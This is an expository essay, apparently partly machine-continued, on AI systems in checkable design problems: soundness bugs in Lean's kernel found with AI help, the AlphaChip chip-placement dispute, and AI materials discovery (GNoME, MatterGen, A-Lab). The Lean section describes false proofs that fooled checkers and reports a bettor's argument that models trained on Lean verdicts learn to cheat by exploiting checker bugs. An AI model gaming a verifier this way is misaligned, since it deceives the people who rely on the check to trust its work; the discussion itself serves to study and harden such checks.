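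The second checker helped because fooling both programs took two separate bugs, one of which no longer worked on an updated copy. But it did not guarantee that a false proof would be caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a proof can combine a bug in the kernel with an unrelated bug in an external checker, and urges anyone who handles untrusted proofs to update both.

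Separate kernels can still share weaknesses. Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because he had carried over that part of its design. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that in August a different invalid proof got past both the official kernel and nanoda, another alternative kernel. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have caught it.

### More bugs and faster repairs

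People using AI found many other bugs that summer. A week before fixing the Collatz bug, Lean's developers repaired one that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect users of comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel in the August release. Two, including the Collatz fix, repaired bugs that could have fooled comparator when it used the official kernel alone. The rest closed smaller holes or added precautions.

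*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug outside the kernel that the company's staff found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean could carry out the same calculation in two ways and get different answers. The company used this to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with check marks in the editor. Readers could still detect the false proof from its list of axioms, which showed that it relied on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Lean's developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days.

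Other proof assistants have had bugs like Lean's. AI also helped people find seven in the kernel of Rocq, formerly called Coq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many others have had them too.

Kernels may have seemed reliable mainly because nobody had attacked them this hard, in which case stronger models will keep finding bugs. The same pressure may also be making the checkers better, since people reported the bugs and developers often repaired them within hours. The record supports both views, but it includes only bugs that somebody reported, as Kumar, Selsam and the others did. It doesn't show how often a prover might exploit a bug that no one has noticed.

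AI has also helped to build stronger checkers. Lean has come with four additional kernels since October, and one command runs them all (Leonardo de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and proved that it is consistent. Anything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof without slowing con-leche down. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

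The argument is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. De Moura worries more about the compiler and the other software con-leche runs on, which nobody has proved correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers, so a single compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

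Proof size is a harder problem. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One newer project has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels will not scale to projects that large. Only well-equipped organisations might then be able to provide independent checking.

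Two specialists have bet $256 on whether all this will be enough. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max predicts that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass comparator, and that experts will need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. Thomas predicts this will not happen. Either a bug or a subtle misstatement would count as a flaw.

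Max's reason is that companies train models on Lean's verdicts, so a model gets the same reward for fooling the checker as for finding a proof. He points out that this kind of training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs because someone asked them to look, or found some by cheating during training.

Thomas also expects models to cheat and more bugs to appear, but he thinks experts would notice quickly. Comparator exports a proof as a static file, which can't run code or respond to the people examining it. Experts can load the file into a fresh copy of Lean and test it in as many ways as they like, and an exploit that survives one test will often fail another. Even displaying the faulty part of the Collatz disproof in Lean's editor produced an error.

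This is a good reason to expect people to catch bugs, but a much weaker reason to expect them to catch misstatements. A proof of the wrong theorem is valid and passes every test, so someone has to notice that a definition doesn't match what mathematicians mean by the term. Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers this possibility, and it may be Max's best chance of winning.

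## What does chip layout show about search in a closed design space?

Unlike proofs, which Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects, legal chip layouts can differ greatly in quality, so engineers look for the best one they can find in the time they have. Layout is a *closed world*, meaning a problem whose allowed moves and success condition are fully specified in advance. Engineers know the components, the chip's outline and the placement rules before the search starts, and they choose the score that a program should improve. Researchers have tried a learned agent, hand-written searches and commercial software on the same designs, so we can compare these approaches more directly than we can for theorem provers.

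### Placing the large blocks

A chip can contain millions of small logic gates, called *standard cells*, and some much larger ready-made blocks, called *macros*, such as memory arrays. The *netlist* is the list of connections between them. In macro placement, an engineer or a program chooses a position for every macro. Other software then places the standard cells in the remaining space and routes the wires. Macros can't overlap or cover blocked areas, and they have to leave enough room for the cells and wires.

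Researchers often test layout methods on Ariane, a processor with 133 macros. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) describes a method from Google that divides the chip into a grid averaging 30 rows and 30 columns. On a grid of 900 squares, there are 900^133, or about 10^393, ways to assign Ariane's macros to squares, though macros overlap in many of them. A computer that checked a trillion layouts per second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^30. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best layout for every design, and there probably isn't one.

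A program that can't try every layout needs a way to compare the ones it does try. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that commercial software takes many hours, and sometimes more than a day, to evaluate one layout properly. Their method needs hundreds of thousands of examples, so they use a proxy score that takes a fraction of a second. In the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, it is

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

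and lower is better. Density measures how tightly components crowd together, and congestion measures how heavily the wires would load the available routing space.

The wirelength term uses an estimate, because the wires don't exist yet. A *net* is a group of pins that the wires have to join. The program draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains all of a net's pins and adds its width to its height. This is the *half-perimeter wirelength*:

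HPWL = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

For a net with pins at (0,0), (3,4) and (5,1), the smallest rectangle containing the pins is 5 wide and 4 high, so the estimated wirelength is 5 + 4 = 9. The program adds up the estimates for all nets and rescales the total. The proxy cost is this wirelength plus half the density and half the congestion. One layout of Ariane has a wirelength of 0.081, a density of 0.525 and a congestion of 0.814, so its proxy cost is 0.081 + 0.2625 + 0.407, or about 0.75.

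### AlphaChip places one macro at a time

Google researchers published their method in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. Its core is a *policy*, a neural network that chooses the next move. They train the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to a high reward.

The policy starts with an empty canvas and places the macros roughly from largest to smallest. At each step it receives the netlist, the positions so far and the macro to place next, and it gives each grid square a probability. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense. After the last macro, a separate program places clusters of standard cells by treating their connections as springs. The policy then receives its only reward, the negative of the proxy cost. The learning algorithm adjusts the network, and the process repeats.

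Google first trained the policy on 20 blocks from its AI chips, called TPUs. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that a policy trained this way can lay out an unfamiliar block in less than a second. That is close to direct prediction, since the policy never goes back to compare alternatives. To get better layouts, they continued training on the new block for up to six hours. During this *fine-tuning*, the system generates and scores many complete layouts, and the user can keep the best. Like AlphaProof, the system keeps training after it receives the problem, and the producer as a whole is clearly an optimizer.

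Researchers call the policy an agent, and it is one in a narrow sense, because it observes a partial layout, chooses a series of actions and has learned to pursue a high reward. But its only affordances, in Bengio and colleagues' terms, are the free squares on the grid. It can't run a program, send a message or change the scoring formula, so it affects nothing outside the canvas until people decide to use the layout.

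A prover often can't tell in advance which error Lean will report, but every change on the canvas is a predictable result of the policy's own moves. Seeing the effect of one move before choosing the next therefore provides no new information, so a system that output all 133 positions at once could in principle do just as well. Placing macros one by one breaks up a large calculation, but the problem itself doesn't require it.

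### Simulated annealing

The main alternative to AlphaChip in these comparisons is *simulated annealing*, a search method from the 1980s that uses no neural network and does not learn from earlier chips.

The program starts with a layout, makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros, and recalculates the proxy cost. It keeps any change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, the program still keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. Cheng and colleagues start with T at 0.005, so a change that adds 0.005 to the cost has a 37% chance of being kept. Once T has fallen to 0.001, the same change has only a 0.7% chance. By accepting some bad changes early on, the program can escape layouts that no single small change would improve.

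Cheng and colleagues run 80 of these searches in parallel. Nine times during the run, the program replaces the other layouts with copies of the eight best. This is a simple explicit optimizer that uses the same grid and proxy cost as AlphaChip, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the learned policy adds.

In Google's original comparison, the policy produced much better layouts than annealing did. Mirhoseini and colleagues found that annealing's layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion on average, even though annealing ran for 18 hours and their method took no more than six.

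### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers got the opposite result. Cheng, Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt missing parts of Google's code. Their paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), found that annealing and commercial software both did better than Google's method. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, combined this study with an unpublished one by a second Google team in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, which concludes that the method does worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and is also slower. An earlier version, *The False Dawn* (2023), adds that no reinforcement-learning method reached the top five in an open research contest that year.

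Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not run their method as published. The two sides disagree mainly about pre-training, computing power and baselines.

Cheng and colleagues trained the policy from scratch on each test design. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. They say that on Ariane, a policy without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Markov answers that Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time and that its instructions said pre-training wasn't needed to reproduce the results. He adds that in a later Google paper, pre-training on varied blocks saved time but didn't improve the layouts.

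The first assessment used 26 processes to generate trial layouts, compared with 512 in the *Nature* paper, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues also object that training stopped too early and that the test designs used old 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, whereas Google works at 7 nanometres and below. Markov considers the computing power used in the *Nature* paper excessive and points out that annealing had no more of it than Google's method in these tests.

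Markov argues that Google compared its method with a weak version of annealing, which used fewer kinds of moves. Goldie and colleagues object to comparisons with commercial software released after their own work. They also describe a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues say licence terms prevent them from publishing a comparison with named products.

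Both sides have interests at stake. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method. They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had co-written the unpublished study he cited. Markov also alleged misreporting in the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues deny this and report that the journal's second review found in their favour. *Nature* published an addendum in 2024.

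The updated assessment, which a journal accepted in December 2025, addresses most of the technical objections. Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, raised the number of data-generating processes to 256, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept 8 graphics processors because another paper by Google's researchers recommended that setup.

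On Google's public version of Ariane, pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761 in 55 hours, while annealing reached a lower 0.750 in 11 hours with much less hardware. Google's reference result was 0.787, so Cheng and colleagues seem to have run AlphaChip properly. On an enlarged version with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but reached 0.707 with pre-training. Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training can matter, but annealing still did better, with 0.693.

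Results on BlackParrot, a larger processor with 220 macros, show a different problem. The table includes RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other, and a commercial placer from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. *Slack* is the time available for a signal to arrive minus the time it takes. If a signal has 1.3 nanoseconds and takes 1.4, its slack is −0.1 nanoseconds. *Total negative slack* is the sum of all the negative slacks, so values closer to zero are better.

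| Method (BlackParrot, 45 nm) | Proxy cost | Wire after routing (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | not applicable |

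Annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the human expert had the reverse. AlphaChip used 24 times as much compute as annealing and got better timing but a worse proxy cost. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and AlphaChip in three. Cadence's placer had the shortest wires in eight of the nine.

On public designs, the evidence favours the critics, but it doesn't refute Google's claims about its own TPU blocks, which outsiders can't test. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and received none. AlphaChip may do better on blocks that closely resemble those it trained on.

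Every automatic method in the table is an optimizer, and the one with a learned agent has no clear advantage over the others. In protein structure prediction, by contrast, AlphaFold 2's learned mapping outperformed earlier explicit search. One likely reason is that AlphaFold 2 learned from many thousands of experimentally determined structures, whereas Google trained the public AlphaChip model on 20 blocks, and no experiment reveals the best layout of a block.

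### Generators, searches and agents in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have since moved closer to direct prediction. *DiffPlace* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which refines random positions in steps as AlphaFold 3 does. It places all the macros together and can handle a new netlist without further training. *Physics-Guided Geometric Diffusion for Macro Placement Generation* (2026) also solves for the positions jointly instead of making a series of decisions. Neither system has an agent, even in the narrow sense that AlphaChip does, which supports the view that placing macros one by one was optional.

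But designers are also putting optimization back into the generators. *EGGPlacer* (2026) evaluates physical objectives, including heat, on the partly formed layout and uses their gradients to steer the remaining steps. Other methods still search explicitly. *RollPlace* (2026) uses Monte Carlo search, and *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) evolves a set of layouts and then adjusts the most important macros.

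Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now sell language-model agents that operate their existing chip-design programs. Cadence says its InnoStack agent covers the work from turning a design into logic gates, through placement and routing, to the final checks and late changes. Hart (2026) reports in *3nm SoC Design Gains Agentic AI via Cadence and Socionext* that the chip company Socionext is using it for large 3-nanometre chips. Synopsys has announced a platform with seven specialised agents and plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

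The agents rely on the underlying optimizers rather than replacing them. Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that they "all answer to older tools". *PCBRouteAgent* (2026) applies this approach to circuit boards, which pose a similar problem. A language model plans a step, calls a routing tool, then observes and checks the state of the board before deciding what to do next. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), a survey of the earlier stages of chip design, similarly recommends that agents interpret specifications, propose repairs and make sense of feedback, while conventional programs continue to do the simulation and synthesis.

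Feedback is more useful to these agents than to AlphaChip's policy. An engineer who changes a setting in a routing program can't easily predict the timing report that comes back hours later, and the best next change depends on that report. Specialised knowledge matters too. In an interview with All About Industries, *When AI No Longer Just Assists but Controls EDA Workflows*, Siemens argues that general-purpose agents can't reliably configure these tools because public training data contains little of the necessary experience. Siemens has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a specialised agent, but the argument is plausible.

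The new agents can also take far more kinds of action than AlphaChip. They can write scripts, start programs and change files, much like the agents that now prove theorems. But the layout they deliver is still a fixed list of shapes and positions.

### From proxy score to silicon

The proxy cost is the fastest check and the least informative. To test how well it predicts real quality, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs, and ran each through the full commercial process. The rank correlation between proxy cost and wire length was 0.40, but between proxy cost and total negative slack it was only 0.09. If two of these layouts are chosen at random, the one with the lower proxy cost has shorter wires about 70% of the time and better total slack about 55% of the time.

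Goldie and colleagues had dismissed a similar finding from the first assessment because it came from a single 45-nanometre design and excluded layouts with high proxy costs. They also noted that proxies in machine learning often correlate only weakly with the real target. The new test used a 7-nanometre process but again covered only one design and only layouts with low proxy costs. It shows that the proxy is poor at choosing among good layouts, though the proxy may still help reject bad ones. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other factors that affect quality, such as power delivery, and argues for learning the reward from experts' layouts.

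This weakness limits how much a better search can help, because even a layout that minimises the proxy cost may not make a good chip. By contrast, any proof that Lean's kernel accepts is valid, barring a bug.

The next check is to place the standard cells and route the wires. This gives actual wire lengths and better estimates of power and timing, and reveals violations of the manufacturer's spacing rules. Markov explains that timing is hard to predict before routing because routing determines which wires take detours and which run side by side and interfere with each other, and therefore which signals are slow.

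Before a chip is manufactured, engineers run a final set of more accurate analyses called *sign-off*. The test setup in *OpenLayout* (2026), a platform for evaluating chip-design agents, includes separate Synopsys programs to calculate the wires' electrical properties and the delay along each signal path. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, also uses a formal verification program that can check whether the finished circuit has the same logic as the original design. Sign-off can show that every signal should arrive on time under specified conditions, such as a given temperature and voltage. It is less conclusive than a kernel's check of a proof because its timing results depend on the manufacturer's models of transistors and wires.

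Only a manufactured chip can show whether those models were right. Goldie and colleagues report that Google sent 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts to manufacture in three successive generations of TPU. This is good evidence that the layouts meet the demands of a commercial product. Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method on less critical blocks even if it was inferior. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given how much the company spends on TPUs. The chips don't show whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than a rival's, because Google would have to manufacture the same design with both to find out.

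## How far can a computer check a proposed material?

As with a chip layout, software can score a proposed crystal quickly, but only laboratory work can show that the crystal exists and does what people want. The artifact is a composition and a crystal structure. A crystal repeats a small box of atoms, called the *unit cell*, in every direction, so a short file can describe the whole crystal by giving the box's dimensions and each atom's element and position.

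Researchers usually check a proposal in four stages. A learned energy model, a neural network trained on earlier calculations, estimates the crystal's energy almost instantly. *Density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave, gives a better estimate after minutes to days of computing. Researchers then try to make the compound in a laboratory and scatter X-rays off the result to find out what they have made. Finally, they measure the property they wanted, such as stiffness.

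### Energy above the convex hull

A compound can have low energy and still be unstable, because its atoms might have lower energy if they rearranged into other compounds. Suppose A and B are elements. Chemists measure energies relative to the pure elements, so A and B are both at 0. A known compound, AB, is at −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a candidate, A₃B, is at −0.20.

The candidate is more stable than separate A and B. But four atoms of A₃B could also split into two atoms of AB and two of pure A, with an average energy of

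(2 × −0.50 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.25 eV per atom

A mixture of A and AB with the same composition as the candidate, A₃B, has an energy of −0.25 eV per atom. The candidate's energy is 0.05 eV per atom higher, so its atoms would release energy by separating into A and AB. On a graph of energy against the proportion of B, −0.25 is the height at 25% B of the straight line from pure A to AB. The *convex hull* is the chain of such lines that joins the lowest-energy compounds, and a compound on the hull counts as stable. A₃B's *energy above the hull* is 0.05 eV per atom.

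The hull includes only compounds whose energies people have calculated. If A₃B had come out at −0.30, it would have been below the old hull and become part of a new one. But if someone later found A₂B at −0.45, the line from pure A to A₂B would pass through about −0.34 at A₃B's composition, leaving A₃B 0.04 above the hull. Accurate energies can therefore prove that a compound is unstable, but they can't prove it stable as permanently as Lean can prove a theorem, because "stable" only means that nobody has found a lower-energy arrangement yet.

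Standard hull calculations also assume a temperature of absolute zero and don't show how to make the compound. A compound slightly above the hull can still be useful. According to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), the form of hafnium oxide that is useful for its switchable electric polarisation is typically about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, the same distance that A₃B is above its hull.

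### Generating candidates and filtering them

GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposes crystals in bulk and discards most of them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that took known crystals and replaced some or all of the atoms of one element with another, which gave more than a billion candidates over the whole project. Ten neural networks estimated each candidate's energy, and the program kept candidates whose median estimate was no more than 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. DFT then calculated the energy of the most promising structure for each composition. The results became new training data, the stable crystals became new starting points, and the cycle ran six times.

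In the first round, fewer than 6% of the structures that reached DFT were stable, but by the last round more than 80% were. A second method, which started from a chemical formula alone and tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms, improved from under 3% to 33%. GNoME could produce its own training data because DFT is an informative check that needs only a computer, whereas AlphaFold 2 had to learn from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

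GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the hull as it stood before the project. Many of them displaced each other, as A₂B displaced A₃B, leaving 381,000 on the final hull. Merchant and colleagues tested some of the results with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the two- and three-element compounds remained stable. Laboratories working independently had made 736 of the stable structures. This is good evidence that GNoME can find compounds that exist, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

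GNoME is clearly an optimizer, since it searches for candidate crystals with low energy. It responds to results only by retraining its networks and choosing which crystals to simulate next, so it is an agent at most in the narrow sense that AlphaProof is.

### Starting from the property

A user who wants a very stiff material has to search GNoME's list for one. MatterGen, from Microsoft, instead takes the desired property as an input and generates crystals to match. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it on 607,683 known or calculated structures. It uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, but has to recover the elements and the shape of the unit cell as well as the atoms' positions. Zeni and colleagues then trained versions of it on smaller sets of crystals with known properties, so that the requested value of a property steers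 what they generate.

Each crystal comes from direct prediction. Zeni and colleagues ran DFT on 1,024 of them and counted a crystal as stable if it was within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. By that standard, 75% were stable, as our A₃B would be. Only 3% were below the hull. About 61% of the generated structures matched nothing in the reference databases.

In one test, the direct method did much better than filtering. The goal was to find new crystals with a *bulk modulus*, or resistance to compression, above 400 gigapascals (GPa), using at most 180 DFT calculations of the property. MatterGen found 106, while screening a list of existing candidates found 40. When the goal was to find structures on the hull, MatterGen was more efficient than swapping atoms in known crystals only for compounds of five elements. For compounds of three or four, swapping atoms was about as efficient or more so.

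Zeni and colleagues also tried to make some of the crystals. They generated 32,768 candidates, 8,192 for each of four bulk moduli, and filtered them by novelty, calculated stability and oxygen content. Experts chose four of the remaining 75, and the laboratory made one of those, an oxide of tantalum and chromium with the formula TaCr₂O₆. So the producer as a whole, including the filters and the experts, selects among many candidates, although the generator itself doesn't compare them.

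The target for this compound was 200 GPa, and DFT predicted 222. To test it, the laboratory pressed a tiny tip into the sample and measured *E*, its stiffness under stretching. Zeni and colleagues converted this to the bulk modulus *K* with a standard formula:

*K* = *E* / (3(1 − 2*ν*))

Here *ν* describes how much a material narrows when stretched. The value used, 0.30, came from DFT and gives *K* = *E*/1.2. Even the final measurement of *K* therefore depends partly on a calculation. If *ν* were really 0.28, an estimate of 169 GPa would fall to 154 GPa.

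Four measurements gave an average of 158 GPa and a maximum of 169. Zeni and colleagues prefer the maximum because the sample was a powder that probably contained gaps, which would make it seem softer. They report a result within 20% of the target, which is true of the maximum, at about 16% too low, but not of the average, at 21% too low.

### When is a compound new?

Chemists have criticised both systems for predicting compounds that may already be known. DFT normally needs a definite element at each position, but in a real crystal, similar metals often share the same positions at random. A computer can therefore list one particular ordering of the metals as a new compound, even though a laboratory that tries to make it gets the known disordered compound.

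Heat is the main reason. Mixing two metals at random in equal amounts lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 for each position they share, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is 0.076 eV. GNoME predicted TbSmSeO₂ with terbium and samarium in separate positions. They are two of its five atoms, so mixing them would lower the free energy by about 0.03 eV per atom. That is nearly three times the average error of GNoME's networks, 0.011 eV per atom, but a calculation at absolute zero leaves it out.

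Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, use this example and point out that the two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix. The result would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. They also picked ten entries at random from GNoME's list of stable structures and found a known structure corresponding to each. They concluded that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

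Cheetham and Seshadri also question how useful the list is. About 11% of its 384,870 entries contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium, which is available only in minute amounts. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described 380,000 "stable materials that could power future technologies". Cheetham and Seshadri would call a compound a material only once someone has shown that it does something useful.

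Cheetham and Seshadri's sample of ten shows that new types of structure are rare in GNoME's list, but a known structure with a new composition can still be a new compound. They found the overall compositions credible and the approach sound. The open problems that Merchant and colleagues had listed included the effects of disorder and whether anyone can make the compounds.

MatterGen's one laboratory success has run into the same difficulty. Zeni and colleagues reported that their sample was a disordered version of TaCr₂O₆. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample is essentially an oxide first described in 1971. That oxide has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and it was in the database that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. The original analysis of the X-ray data treated the atoms as perfectly still, which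 is physically impossible. When Juelsholt corrected this, tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, which is closer to the known compound's 50% than to the 33% that MatterGen proposed.

Juelsholt warns that the new figure may also be off, because Zeni and colleagues did not describe their instrument in enough detail. If it is roughly right, though, the stiffness measurement was of a somewhat different compound from the one MatterGen designed. The known oxide is also stiffer, with a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, Juelsholt found no known compounds except some iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already flagged as probably disordered.

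### A laboratory that chooses its own experiments

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, automates the stage after DFT. Robots weigh, mix and bake powders, then take an X-ray pattern of the product, which software uses to identify the compounds in it. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues ran the lab for 17 days on a list of 58 predicted compounds. They originally reported that it had made 41 of these new materials.

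Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made no new materials. They found faults in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes. In 24 cases there was no evidence that the metals were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered compound could explain the sample. In 18, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data too badly to show that the compound had been made.

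About two years after publication, Szymanski and colleagues corrected the paper. Their *Author Correction* explains that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data. The corrected result is 36 successes out of 57 targets.

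This concession about novelty leaves some of the disagreement about identification unresolved. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of it. A known disordered compound can therefore count as a success for them, while Leeman and colleagues see it as a sign that the prediction was wrong.

Software can at least catch some of these cases early. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reports an automatic search of the main crystal database that took seconds to find close matches for all 43 compounds the A-Lab had originally reported making fully or partly. Two of the matches had the same composition as the reported compound. A close match doesn't prove that two compounds are the same, but it helps people decide which claims to examine.

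The A-Lab also shows when a one-shot answer is not enough. MatterGen can deliver a structure without any lab work, but a system that has to deliver the actual powder needs a recipe that works. *Future Labs*, a set of slides about the A-Lab, notes that there are no well-defined rules for choosing ingredients and that first attempts often produce none of the target. The result of a failed attempt then affects what to try next, so observing it is useful in the same way that later observations are in an open-ended problem.

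For example, the A-Lab's first recipes for the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two intermediate compounds that were almost as stable as the target, so only 0.008 eV per atom remained to drive the last step. Based on this result, the software selected ingredients that reacted through a different intermediate, which left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The A-Lab produced six of its 36 successful targets only after this feedback. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five initial recipes. If none gave a yield above 50%, a second program used the results to design more. The initial recipes produced the other 30 targets. A system that wrote its recipes in one batch, without using any results, would therefore have achieved most of what the A-Lab did, provided that someone carried them out.

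That may underestimate what feedback could do, because the A-Lab had few ways to respond. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 clear failures, but the lab's software had no option to regrind a sample or bake it for longer. When people reground the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it. But the targets covered only a narrow range, since all of them were on the hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. In at least two cases, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and YbMoO₄, they think DFT was probably wrong and the target wasn't stable.

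The A-Lab is a specialised agent by Bengio and colleagues' criteria, and unlike AlphaChip's policy, it acts on the physical world. It produces a powder and a recipe, neither of which contains an optimizer. It tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, whereas Lean checks each of h1's edits within moments. The A-Lab also uses its own analysis of the X-ray patterns to decide what to do next, so if the software misidentifies a product, the A-Lab can stop at the wrong compound, much as a prover stops when a faulty checker accepts its file.

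### Self-driving laboratories in 2026

Researchers call a system like this a *self-driving laboratory*. In the National Academies' *Autonomous Materials Discovery and Optimization* (2023), the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik defines it as a machine that uses data from samples it has made to decide what to make next.

Many such laboratories improve recipes instead of looking for unknown crystals. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes one that searches hundreds of combinations of catalysts and reaction conditions. Another, PoLARIS, makes tiny lead-free light-emitting plates and found brighter ones in 12 hours, according to StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*. The disputes about novelty matter much less here, because a laboratory trying to make a brighter material can measure brightness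 directly, whether or not the compound is new.

Language-model agents have also begun to take over some of the planning. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in July 2026 that the A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. People still set the direction of research, and when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. In a biochemistry project, an OpenAI agent used robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks to run more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds, and it cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. As in materials research, the agent could use the results of each round to plan the next.

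Carrying out a plan can be harder for these systems than writing one. R&D World describes tests of AutoLabs, a system of language-model agents that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot. Its final version loaded the instructions correctly for four of five benchmark experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two.

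## Can a network that outputs artifacts be searching internally?

Nobody programmed a search over alternatives into AlphaFold 2's network or MatterGen's generator, but training determines the details of what a network computes and could have produced an internal search. A network that runs its own search would be a mesa-optimizer. Researchers have found planning inside networks that play games. Inside networks that predict protein structures, they have found step-by-step refinement and good evidence of a learned way to score structures. They have not found these networks comparing rival structures, but the studies did not set out to test for that.

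### Refinement, search and outward goals

These findings are easy to confuse, so a simpler problem may help. Suppose a program has to find the square root of 2.

- *Iterative refinement* improves a single answer. The program starts from 1 and repeatedly replaces its current number *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. This gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, and the program never considers a second candidate.
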